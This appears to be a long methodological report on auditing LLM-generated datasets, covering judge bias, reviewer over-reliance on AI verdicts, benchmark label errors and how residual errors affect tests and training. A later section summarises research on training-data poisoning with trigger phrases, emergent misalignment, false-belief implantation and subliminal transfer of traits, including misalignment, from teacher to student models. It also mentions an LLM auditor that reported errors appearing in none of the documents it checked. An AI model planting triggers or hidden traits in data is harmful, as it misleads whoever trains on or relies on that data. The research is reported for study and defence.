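The assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same across generating models often fails, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Fiedler summarised a judge's accuracy as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3. A comparison of Qwen and Gemma that used the same error rates for both ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. A team that changes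 the generating model or rewrites its texts should therefore measure the judge's error rates again. For a single corpus with a random human-checked sample, tuned prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

With few labels, the Rogan–Gladen formula can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four LLMs to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and used an LLM judge to check whether each suggestion existed in the relevant catalogue. For films, the judge marked 0.6% to 2.7% of titles as non-existent. After correction, the rates for three of the four models fell below zero.

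Ravikumar attributes this to having only 3 human-confirmed non-existent films, but a single label seems to have mattered even more. From the published figures, the judge appears to have wrongly flagged 1 of 40 real films, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the four raw rates were lower than that, so subtracting the expected false alarms made them negative. One mistake in 40 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, which is too imprecise for correcting a rate of 1%. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

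A judge can estimate a rate well and still be a poor filter, as the toy recommendations show. The judge got 17 of 78 human-checked toys wrong, rejecting 9 that were real and accepting 8 that were not. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of the share of real toys was off by only 1.3 percentage points. If Ravikumar had used the judge as a filter, 8 of the 36 toys it accepted (22%) would not have been in the catalogue.

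## Errors that human reviewers miss

Human labels can correct a judge's pass rate only if the labels are right. Human review removes many errors, but not all of them. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checks reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions can be especially hard for reviewers to spot.

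False statements in generated text usually read as smoothly as true ones. In the university competition described earlier, Wang and colleagues tested how well people could recognise fake news written with AI help. Each of 84 annotators read nine fake and nine real stories, without using the internet, and identified only about 60% of the fakes. They also tended to call stories fake, probably because the organisers had told them to expect some, so the 60% partly reflects general suspicion.

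Prompting the model to adopt a particular style made little difference. Annotators recognised 65% of the resulting stories, compared with 68% of those written from a simple instruction. They recognised only 38% of the stories that the creators had revised by hand, for instance by replacing odd names. However, the published percentages imply that there were 13 such stories, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 68%. These figures show how little a reviewer can tell from reading alone, but they are not error rates for a corpus check, in which reviewers can normally look things up.

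Knowing the intended label can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose an article is supposed to contain one small alteration, but the model didn't make it. A reviewer who expects an error may assume it is in a detail they didn't look up. In MANYFAKE, Wang and colleagues had reviewers judge each article against its generation goal, so the reviewers knew what kind of falsehood to expect. No comparison group reviewed the articles without this information, so its effect is unknown.

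Weak subject knowledge and fatigue probably also cause reviewers to miss errors, although fatigue is poorly measured. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) lists fatigue among the causes of labelling errors but does not test its effect. Huang and colleagues noticed their experts' attention declining over long sessions but did not report how many errors this caused.

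### Seeing a model's verdict first

Many teams save time by having people approve or correct a model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of this in a preregistered experiment, which means that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. It involved 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, the crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt under each of four conditions:

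- no suggestions
- a list of suggested labels from GPT-4, without naming the source
- the same list, described as coming from AI
- the same labels, already highlighted in the form

The suggestions had a large effect, however the form presented them. The table gives the average share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
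|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key for scoring GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, was 0.47 against the key from unassisted people and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's labels were the same both times. In a similar test, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations, since the theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

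Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence than those who did not, took no less time, and did about equally well on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so the usual signs of careless work did not reveal the suggestions' influence. Agreement between annotators is not a reliable check either, because people who see the same suggestions tend to agree with each other.

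It is less clear how far this result applies to factual checks. An excerpt can reasonably fit several themes, so someone who accepts a plausible suggestion hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that the unassisted crowd missed. In a factual check, however, the reviewer can find evidence that contradicts a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than specialists.

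Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested factual checks directly. They used sentences written by Google's Gemini models whose accuracy careful raters had already established. An AI fact-checker searched for evidence and gave a verdict on each sentence. Crowdworkers then rated the sentences with different parts of its output in view. These results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

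| What the crowdworkers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

People follow a model's verdict on factual questions too, at least when the questions are hard and the verdict comes with an explanation. A wrong verdict shown alone had no statistically significant effect. Practice didn't solve the problem. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, but showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences.

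When reviewers checking a corpus follow an accurate judge, their verdicts may improve on average, but they may also miss the defects that the judge missed, which the human check is supposed to find. Human labels that are biased towards the judge's verdicts also make the judge look more accurate than it is, so the Rogan–Gladen formula and prediction-powered inference would correct too little for the judge's errors.

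### Errors that survive a second check

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, found many errors in annotations that had already passed quality control. Experts had used the team's DataRubrics scheme to record properties of 100 dataset papers, such as whether people or models produced the annotations. A second expert reviewed each record and corrected any problems. The team then re-annotated 100 data points with help from GPT-4.1 mini's output, and judged 26% of the checked annotations to be wrong. Reviewers had often overlooked fine details, and many of the errors were human annotations classified as model-generated.

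If the 100 data points were a random sample, the exact confidence interval for the error rate is 18% to 36%. This range doesn't apply directly to reviewing generated texts, because finding a detail in a long research paper is a different task. The re-annotation may also have overestimated the errors, since whoever did it worked from a model's output and could have been influenced by its answers. The model itself made similar misclassifications.

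The original quality check had a related weakness, because the second expert started from the first expert's answers. Correcting a completed form takes less effort than filling in a blank one, but it also makes it easier to leave a plausible wrong answer unchanged.

### When a judge finds more errors than a person

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, built a training dataset called PersonaKnob. Each instance contains a scenario, a good response, and flawed responses that should each fail in exactly one respect. After filtering, an LLM judge and a graduate student independently audited a random sample:

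| Defect | Rate found by the LLM judge | Rate found by the student |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is unrealistic or contradicts itself | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| The good response distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| A flawed response is trivially wrong or fails in several respects | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The judge found more errors than the student on all nine of the detailed criteria behind these figures. The team concluded that the judge was oversensitive and the student's rates were more reliable, but the same pattern would appear if the student had missed about half the errors. The team also added up the student's three rates to get an "upper bound" of 10.8% for instances with any defect, which is valid only if the student missed nothing. The judge's rates add up to 21.8%.

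LLM judges can be oversensitive. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find errors planted in batches of academic papers. As the batches grew, it began to report absurd phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that appeared in none of the documents. A check based on Wikipedia was more balanced. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators confirmed 78% of its "unsupported" verdicts and 76% of its "supported" ones.

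Settling the disagreement about PersonaKnob would require someone to judge the disputed instances without knowing which auditor had flagged them. Nahum and colleagues ran this kind of check on four older datasets, whose texts are labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. A group of LLMs relabelled 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then independently judged every example on which the LLMs disagreed with the original label. They saw the examples in random order, without either label, and discussed any differences afterwards.

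The LLMs disputed 182 of the 640 labels and were right in 84 of those cases (46%), as calculated from the published percentages. The share they got right ranged from 28% to 62% across datasets. When the LLMs were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong. Disputes between a person and a model needed a third check because neither was right often enough to settle them.

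Suppose the PersonaKnob audit had covered 1,000 good responses, and the judge flagged the 35 that the student had flagged plus another 39. If a third reviewer upheld only 3 of those 39, the judge would be oversensitive. If the reviewer upheld 35 of them, the student would have missed half the errors. At the 46% rate, the reviewer would uphold 18, and the true error rate would be at least 5.3%, between the two published figures. The third reviewer should also read some responses that both auditors flagged and some that neither did. Nahum and colleagues accepted every label that the LLMs agreed with, so any mistakes shared by the LLMs and the original annotators remained.

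### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate how many defects two reviewers both missed from the overlap between their flags. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers mark the fish they catch, release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

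If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defective texts, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

On the likeliest reading of the MANYFAKE figures, both researchers flagged 18 articles and only one of them flagged another 31. If the 31 were split evenly, each researcher flagged 33.5 on average, so

N = 33.5 × 33.5 / 18 = 62.

The two reviewers found 49 defects between them, and both missed about 13 more. Including those would raise the raw defect rate in the sample from 10.2% to 13.0%. If the filters caught none of the 13, the residual error rate would be (18 + 13) / 449 = 6.9% instead of 4.0%.

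This estimate is very imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for the number missed runs from 5 to more than 30. An uneven split would lower the estimate, to about 8 if one researcher made 25 of the 31 single flags, and to zero if one made all of them. The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- Both reviewers checked the same texts against the same definition of a defect.
- They worked independently.
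- Every flag marks a real defect.
- All defects are about equally easy to find.

False alarms make the estimate too high because two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm. If 5 of the flags that each researcher alone raised were mistaken, the estimated number missed would fall from 13 to 6.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose a corpus has 100 obvious defects, such as refusals, and 100 subtle ones, such as misleading omissions. Each reviewer independently finds 90% of the obvious defects and 20% of the subtle ones:

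| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual defects | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reviewer | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by both | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Found by at least one | 99 | 36 | 135 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 142 |

Applied to all the defects together, the method estimates that the reviewers missed 7, but they missed 65. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found many of the same obvious defects, which makes them look thorough. Estimating each kind of defect separately gives the right totals here, but MANYFAKE has too few flags to do this.

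Defects that neither reviewer could have found, such as a false claim on a web page they both trust, don't affect the estimate. A check in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had this limitation because two new annotators relabelled 50 claims using the same passages on which the original verdicts were based. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims, which shows that people interpreted the passages in the same way. To find out whether a passage was wrong or a better one existed, the new annotators would have had to search for evidence themselves.

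The MANYFAKE researchers used the same rubric and may have consulted the same fact-checking sites. 13 is probably too low unless many of their flags were false alarms.

### Ways to catch more errors

Planting errors, as Huang and colleagues did among their experts' claims, is the most direct way to test a reviewer. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and 28 natural ones, the texts contain an estimated 28 / 0.7 = 40 natural errors. With only 20 planted errors, the range for that estimate is about 32 to 61. The team should also include texts known to be sound, to measure false alarms, and remove all the planted texts before publishing the corpus.

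Planted errors are a useful test only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into research papers. In an audit of 50 of them, people rated 34% as not flowing coherently from one sentence to the next, which could alert a reviewer who hadn't understood the error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors of several types. All the systems struggled with omissions, and none found any of the errors in one group of 7. A test made up of wrong dates would therefore be a poor measure of how well a reviewer notices missing context. In the Elmsworth corpus, some planted errors should be deletions of a fact, such as the county-wide fall in accidents.

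Planted errors can also reveal a checker that approves nearly everything. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information from published studies and asked an LLM to check it. The LLM approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, citing page numbers in support of the swapped entries. A human reviewer who gives a source for every verdict may also look thorough while missing errors, so someone should check a few of the sources.

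In a blind review, reviewers don't see information that could influence their verdict, such as an LLM judge's score or another reviewer's flag. The generation goal is harder to hide, because reviewers need it to recognise a correction. They can first write down what the article claims and whether the evidence supports it, then see the goal and decide whether the article meets it.

Reviewers who need to see a model's verdict should record their own first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which doing so reduced over-reliance on AI. *User eXperience Perception Insights Dataset (UXPID)* (Kulyabin, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) used the same precaution when three experts checked a model's analysis of 32 forum discussions. The experts agreed exactly with 73% of its 640 answers and disagreed slightly with another 14%. However, the team revised the prompts after each of three rounds and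 tested them on the same discussions. If the same experts took part throughout, they had already seen the model's earlier answers by the second round. A new sample for each round would have kept the check blind.

Little direct evidence supports rotating reviewers between batches, but it takes almost no extra effort. Before the PersonaKnob audit, four students each reviewed a separate batch, so errors that one student tended to miss could have gone unnoticed throughout that batch. If the students had shared some instances and changed partners, the team could have compared their rejection rates and seen whether one of them was unusually lenient. Shorter sessions are a similarly easy precaution against fatigue.

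Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. In Jain and colleagues' first round, individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among an average of 5.5 people was right 80.6%. If five people with 75% accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, so many of the crowdworkers must have been wrong about the same sentences.

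A second specialist from a different background is more likely to notice different errors. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts, for example, found mistakes that fact-checkers had missed. The second specialist should work independently, because in Huang and colleagues' pilot a second reviewer from a neighbouring field often deferred to the first. An LLM can also serve as the second checker. In the fake-news competition, annotators recognised 67% of the fake local stories and GPT-4o recognised 29%, but GPT-4o did better on the stories that people had revised by hand. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a team should still choose a second checker partly for its ability to find what the first one misses, and can test that ability by planting errors.

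## What residual errors do to tests and to training

Reviewers rarely find every defect, so a team has to decide how many it can accept, which depends on how the data will be used. A corpus with 4% wrong labels may train a useful classifier but be too inaccurate for comparing the best detectors. The same mistake repeated a hundred times also does more damage in training than a hundred unrelated mistakes.

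### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a test asks whether articles are real or fake, and a share x of its labels are wrong. A model with true accuracy a gets credit when its answer and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to difficulty, its expected score is

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)x.

With x = 4%, the residual error rate in the MANYFAKE sample, the scores are:

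| True accuracy | Score | Share of apparent errors due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.2% | 67% |
| 95% | 91.4% | 44% |
| 70% | 68.4% | 9% |

The models stay in the right order, and the gap between the top two shrinks only from 3 points to 2.8. But two-thirds of the best model's apparent errors are correct answers, so anyone studying its mistakes would mostly be looking at labeling errors in the test. A benchmark can therefore become less useful as models improve, even if its labels were good enough at first.

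Wrong labels are often related to an item's difficulty, and when they are, they can reverse the ranking of detectors. Suppose a test has 1,000 articles, and 40 of those labelled "fake" are accurate because the generating model corrected the falsehood. A strong detector classifies all 40 as accurate and gets no credit for them. A weaker one classifies 20 as accurate and gets credit for wrongly labelling the other 20 fake.

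| | Stronger detector | Weaker detector |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 980 | 950 |
| Credit on the 960 correctly labelled articles | 940 | 930 |
| Credit on the 40 mislabelled articles | 0 | 20 |
| Score | 94.0% | 95.0% |

In general,

measured lead = true lead − 2 × (the part of the lead that comes from mislabelled texts).

Here the stronger detector's true lead is 30 articles, of which 20 are mislabelled. Each of those 20 counts against the detector instead of for it, so its measured lead is 30 − (2 × 20) = −10. The mislabelled part of the lead can't be larger than x, the share of articles with wrong labels, so wrong labels can't reverse a true lead of more than 2x, which is 8 points here.

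Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which better models did worse. They tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each question. One assumed that a sufficiently strong model would always choose the official answer, and the other that it never would. They flagged the 874 questions that the second curve fitted better. According to an LLM-based check, 81% of these had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,000 others. Those rates imply about 700 faulty questions among the flagged ones and 550 among the rest. If the check was right, better models therefore seem to do worse on more than half of the faulty questions.

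Errors in a test can also raise a model's score. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the labels the audit identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had optimised too closely for them.

### Audits of published benchmarks

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a medical score, such as one for bleeding risk, from a patient's notes. To produce its labels, GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts calculated the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answer to each of the 1,047 test questions five times without seeing the labels. The runs agreed closely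 enough to give an answer for 887 questions. This answer differed from the original label by more than the permitted margin in 220 cases, and Gemini classed another 66 questions as unanswerable from the notes. Together, these make up 27.3% of the test.

Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. They agreed with the new label 37 times and with the original 10 times. If the original label was also right for a fifth of the other disputed questions, the error rate would be about 22%, not 27%. However, this estimate leaves out the 160 questions on which the runs disagreed, some of which are probably mislabeled too.

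Many of the errors were systematic. One script for a coma scale counted the same value twice, which could affect every patient scored with that script. Four frontier models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The true difference may be smaller, because an LLM produced most of the new labels and could have made the same mistakes as the models tested.

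Tests written by people can have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions with help from models. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may come from clearer wording, which can make a question easier as well as fairer.

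The choice of labels to check also affects how corrections change a model's test score. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models selected 363 doubtful labels from a test of word meanings, and people changed 211 of them. On those 211, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. The gains probably outnumber the losses so heavily because models helped choose the labels, and models are unlikely to flag a wrong label that they agree with.

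*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in an image benchmark. For one model, 26% of the answers originally marked wrong were then marked right, and 13% of those originally marked right were then marked wrong, so its accuracy rose by only one point. The ranking of models changed little, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means that about 95% of pairs stayed in the same order if there were no ties. This suggests that wrong labels often distort scores more than rankings, although text benchmarks may differ.

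### Scattered and systematic errors in training

Wrong labels in training data teach a model wrong answers. Scattered errors partly cancel out, but systematic errors reinforce each other.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared scattered and systematic label errors. They trained a small model to choose between options, such as which department should handle a message, using 2,818 examples that an LLM had written and labelled. They then repeated the training with some labels deliberately changed. For scattered errors, they chose a wrong option at random. For systematic errors, they always chose the wrong option that models trained on the original labels were most likely to confuse with the right one.

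| Changed training labels | Accuracy on unchanged test labels |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, scattered | 86.7% |
| 20%, scattered | 83.5% |
| 40%, scattered | 78.1% |
| 20%, systematic | 79.4% |

At an error rate of 20%, systematic label errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as scattered ones. Training on 564 examples with their original labels gave an accuracy of 79.8%, slightly better than training on the full set of 2,818 with systematic errors. In such a case, correcting the labels would help far more than generating additional examples. These comparisons are rough, because each result with changed labels comes from a single training run.

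Real LLM labelling errors seem to be partly systematic. A second LLM disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 33 of these cases it chose a different option from a list, and about half of those choices were the option most easily confused with the original label. Khan and Misri estimate that errors at that rate in the training data would lower accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points, depending on how systematic they were.

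Ye and colleagues measured the effect of errors in MedCalc-Bench's labels by training two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, both copies started at 28% accuracy. The first reached 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap is so large partly because these questions were among the most disputed. On all 887 questions, the gap was about 9 percentage points, but there the recalculated labels also served as the answer key, which favoured the second copy.

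Teams can reduce the damage from residual errors without rereading every example. Nahum and colleagues improved trained models by up to 4% by removing or reversing labels that a group of LLMs confidently disputed. Ashok and May found that adding as few as 125 human-made examples to fully generated training data also improved models, perhaps because people don't share the generator's systematic errors.

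### False and harmful training texts

Training on bad answers in one field can make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share of bad ones. They then asked it 44 other questions and counted replies that were malicious or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Such replies appeared once 25% of the training answers contained subtly incorrect health advice, or once 75% contained insecure code.

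When 5% of the data was bad, a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters had already become stronger, although the model still gave no misaligned replies. A clean result on a behavioural test therefore doesn't prove that the bad data had no effect.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes a similar experiment in four fields. Its abstract reports that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically reduced performance in the field concerned, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. This contradiction makes the paper a poor basis for setting a limit on incorrect data.

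The share of bad examples in a dataset only partly indicates how much harm they will do, because some are far more harmful than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced 20%.

The number of deliberately planted texts in training data can matter more than their share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Planting 250 such documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but planting 100 was not. For the largest models, which saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,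 the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

Ordinary errors probably don't work the same way, since clean text can contradict a false claim but contains nothing about a secret trigger. Still, the result shows that a dataset with a low error rate can be harmful. If a corpus of one million texts contained 250 planted ones, a random sample of 500 would have an 88% chance of including none of them.

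Two experiments suggest that a mistake repeated throughout a corpus is much more serious for training than one that occurs in a single article. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a small model on 40 false facts. It accepted 8% of them when each appeared in one document, 28% when each appeared in 100, and 32% when each appeared in 500. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically adopted a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more. The two experiments measured belief differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

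Misleading framing can affect a model even when the figures are right. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on text that included such posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. They ran the training three times and asked each resulting model to write 12 short texts about the fires. Of the 36 texts, 15 asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

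The effect varied, appearing in 2 to 8 of each model's 12 answers. But the misleading wording led to claims about arrests even when the training posts gave the correct figure of 24. A reviewer who checked only the number would have approved those posts.

### Traits that reading cannot reveal

A corpus can also influence a model without containing a false or harmful statement. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method:

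1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains something other than numbers.
4. The researchers train a "student", which is a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

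Students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

A human reviewer would find nothing wrong with these number sequences. Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose, which is closer to most generated corpora. Their teacher model paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and LLM judges and keyword filters removed unfaithful paraphrases and references to the animal the teacher preferred. The student's preference rose by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, compared with a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. It rose by only 2 to 3 points for elephants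 and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still raised the student's preference for them by 18 points. No human checked that the paraphrases were faithful, so subtle hints could have remained.

The effect depends on how the student is trained:

- **The same original model.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Gisler and colleagues mention one study that did find transfer between different models, but its texts still contained hints of the trait.
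- **The training method.** Nief and colleagues found the effect in open models only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's parameters. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model.
- **Matching instructions.** One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it received the same standard introductory text as in training, but in only 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%.

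Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact for these reasons. But LoRA is a common method, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also found the effect with LoRA in eight other training tasks. When the task was summarising texts, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same conditions apply to the GPT models in the original experiment.

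Reviewers who read a corpus can establish whether its content is sound, but not whether a model trained on it will pick up a trait of the model that wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Training a model from a different family than the one that wrote the data should also reduce the risk. A corpus used only for testing does not carry this risk, because no model is trained on it.

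### Matching the error rate to the use

The rate of wrong labels in a test should be below half the smallest difference the test needs to detect, because wrong labels can only reverse a lead of less than twice that rate. Training has no equally simple limit, because repetition and the type of error matter as much as the rate.

| Intended use | Tolerable errors | Errors that must be near zero |
|---|---|---|
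| Comparing detectors 1 point apart | Under 0.5% wrong labels | Corrections and other wrong labels; disclaimers that reveal the answer |
| Comparing detectors 10 points apart | Under 5% wrong labels | Disclaimers that reveal the answer |
| Training a classifier | Often a few per cent, if scattered | Repeated confusion between the same two classes |
| Training a model to inform or advise people | No general figure | Harmful advice, repeated false claims, misleading framing, planted triggers |

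The limits for tests are cautious because they assume that all of x counts against the better detector. They also cover only wrong labels, not chance differences from using a limited number of texts.

They apply to every comparison the team wants to publish, including those on a single MANYFAKE strategy. By the earlier calculation for clean samples, to show that under 0.5% of one strategy's labels are wrong, the team would have to check about 600 texts, over half of the average strategy's articles, and find no errors.

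If this is too expensive, the team can compare the results with and without the doubtful texts, such as MANYFAKE's unverifiable articles. If the same detector leads in both cases, the doubtful labels don't affect that comparison. If the order changes, the team can't tell which detector is better until someone settles those labels.

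## What to report

Other researchers can rerun a comparison without the doubtful texts only if the team publishes a list of them. Papers rarely describe their human checks in that much detail.

Two large surveys measured what papers report. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to extract the details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote texts, from 1,603 papers on language processing. On a test set, the LLM's answers matched those agreed on by humans 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other (79.2%). *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by models.

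| Detail reported | Share of 2,667 tasks, 2018–2025 | Share of 284 papers, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 86% | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 63% | 77% |
| Guidelines for reviewers | 34% | About half |
| Agreement between reviewers | 40% | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 24% | About 30% |
| Training of reviewers | 19% | No separate figure |

Several figures in the first column come from adding up published counts. The figures for agreement and adjudication are shares of all tasks, including those with a single reviewer, where neither applies. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues found used more than one reviewer, 51% reported agreement.

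The median paper covered only 7 of Mei and colleagues' 20 criteria, even though they gave credit for any information, however little. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040. No paper used a power analysis, a calculation made in advance of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Even fewer papers report an error rate. In the 2023 survey by Klie and colleagues, 18% of the papers with human annotation gave one. The median inspection covered 200 items, and no team gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Of the 293 papers whose annotations came from software or existing sources, only 16 reported a human check, and 10 of those gave an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6%.

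Social scientists who use LLMs to label data leave similar gaps. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used an LLM to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. These papers reported no validation for 8 of the tasks. For 6 others, they reported a comparison between the LLM and human labels but not how well the human coders agreed. In one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

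These surveys cover human annotation and evaluation in general, not just generated datasets. They also count only what papers state, and a team may have trained its reviewers without mentioning it. But checks of generated corpora may be especially prone to thin reporting because they resemble evaluations of model output. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers describe reviewers' work less fully when the goal is to evaluate a model than when it is to build a dataset.

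### A minimum report

With the following ten items, a reader could judge the human check of a generated corpus and redo its arithmetic.

1. The number of texts generated, removed and kept at each stage, for each class, with the model and prompt behind any automatic filter. These counts show whether a filter removed more from some topics than from others. Desai and colleagues describe one team that discarded data after it triggered a content filter, and another that repeated its request until the model gave a number. If the refused material differs from the rest, such steps bias the results.
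2. The stage at which the team drew its sample, the method, and the reason for the sample's size. A random sample of finished texts supports a claim about the corpus, but a handful of early drafts does not.
3. The number of reviewers, how many of them read each text, their expertise and training, and whether they worked independently. Readers also need to know if the reviewers were authors of the paper, or could see an LLM judge's verdicts.
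4. The rubric and the permitted sources. Two teams can report very different error rates for the same texts if only one counts unsupported details as errors.
5. The full table of verdicts before adjudication, and the method of adjudication. Kappa alone can mislead, because it depends on how many texts the reviewers flagged. With three or more reviewers, the table should give the number of texts for each combination of verdicts.
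6. The number of texts rejected for each reason, and the rule for texts with several defects. Someone who needs correct labels but doesn't mind stray formatting can then work out a suitable error rate.
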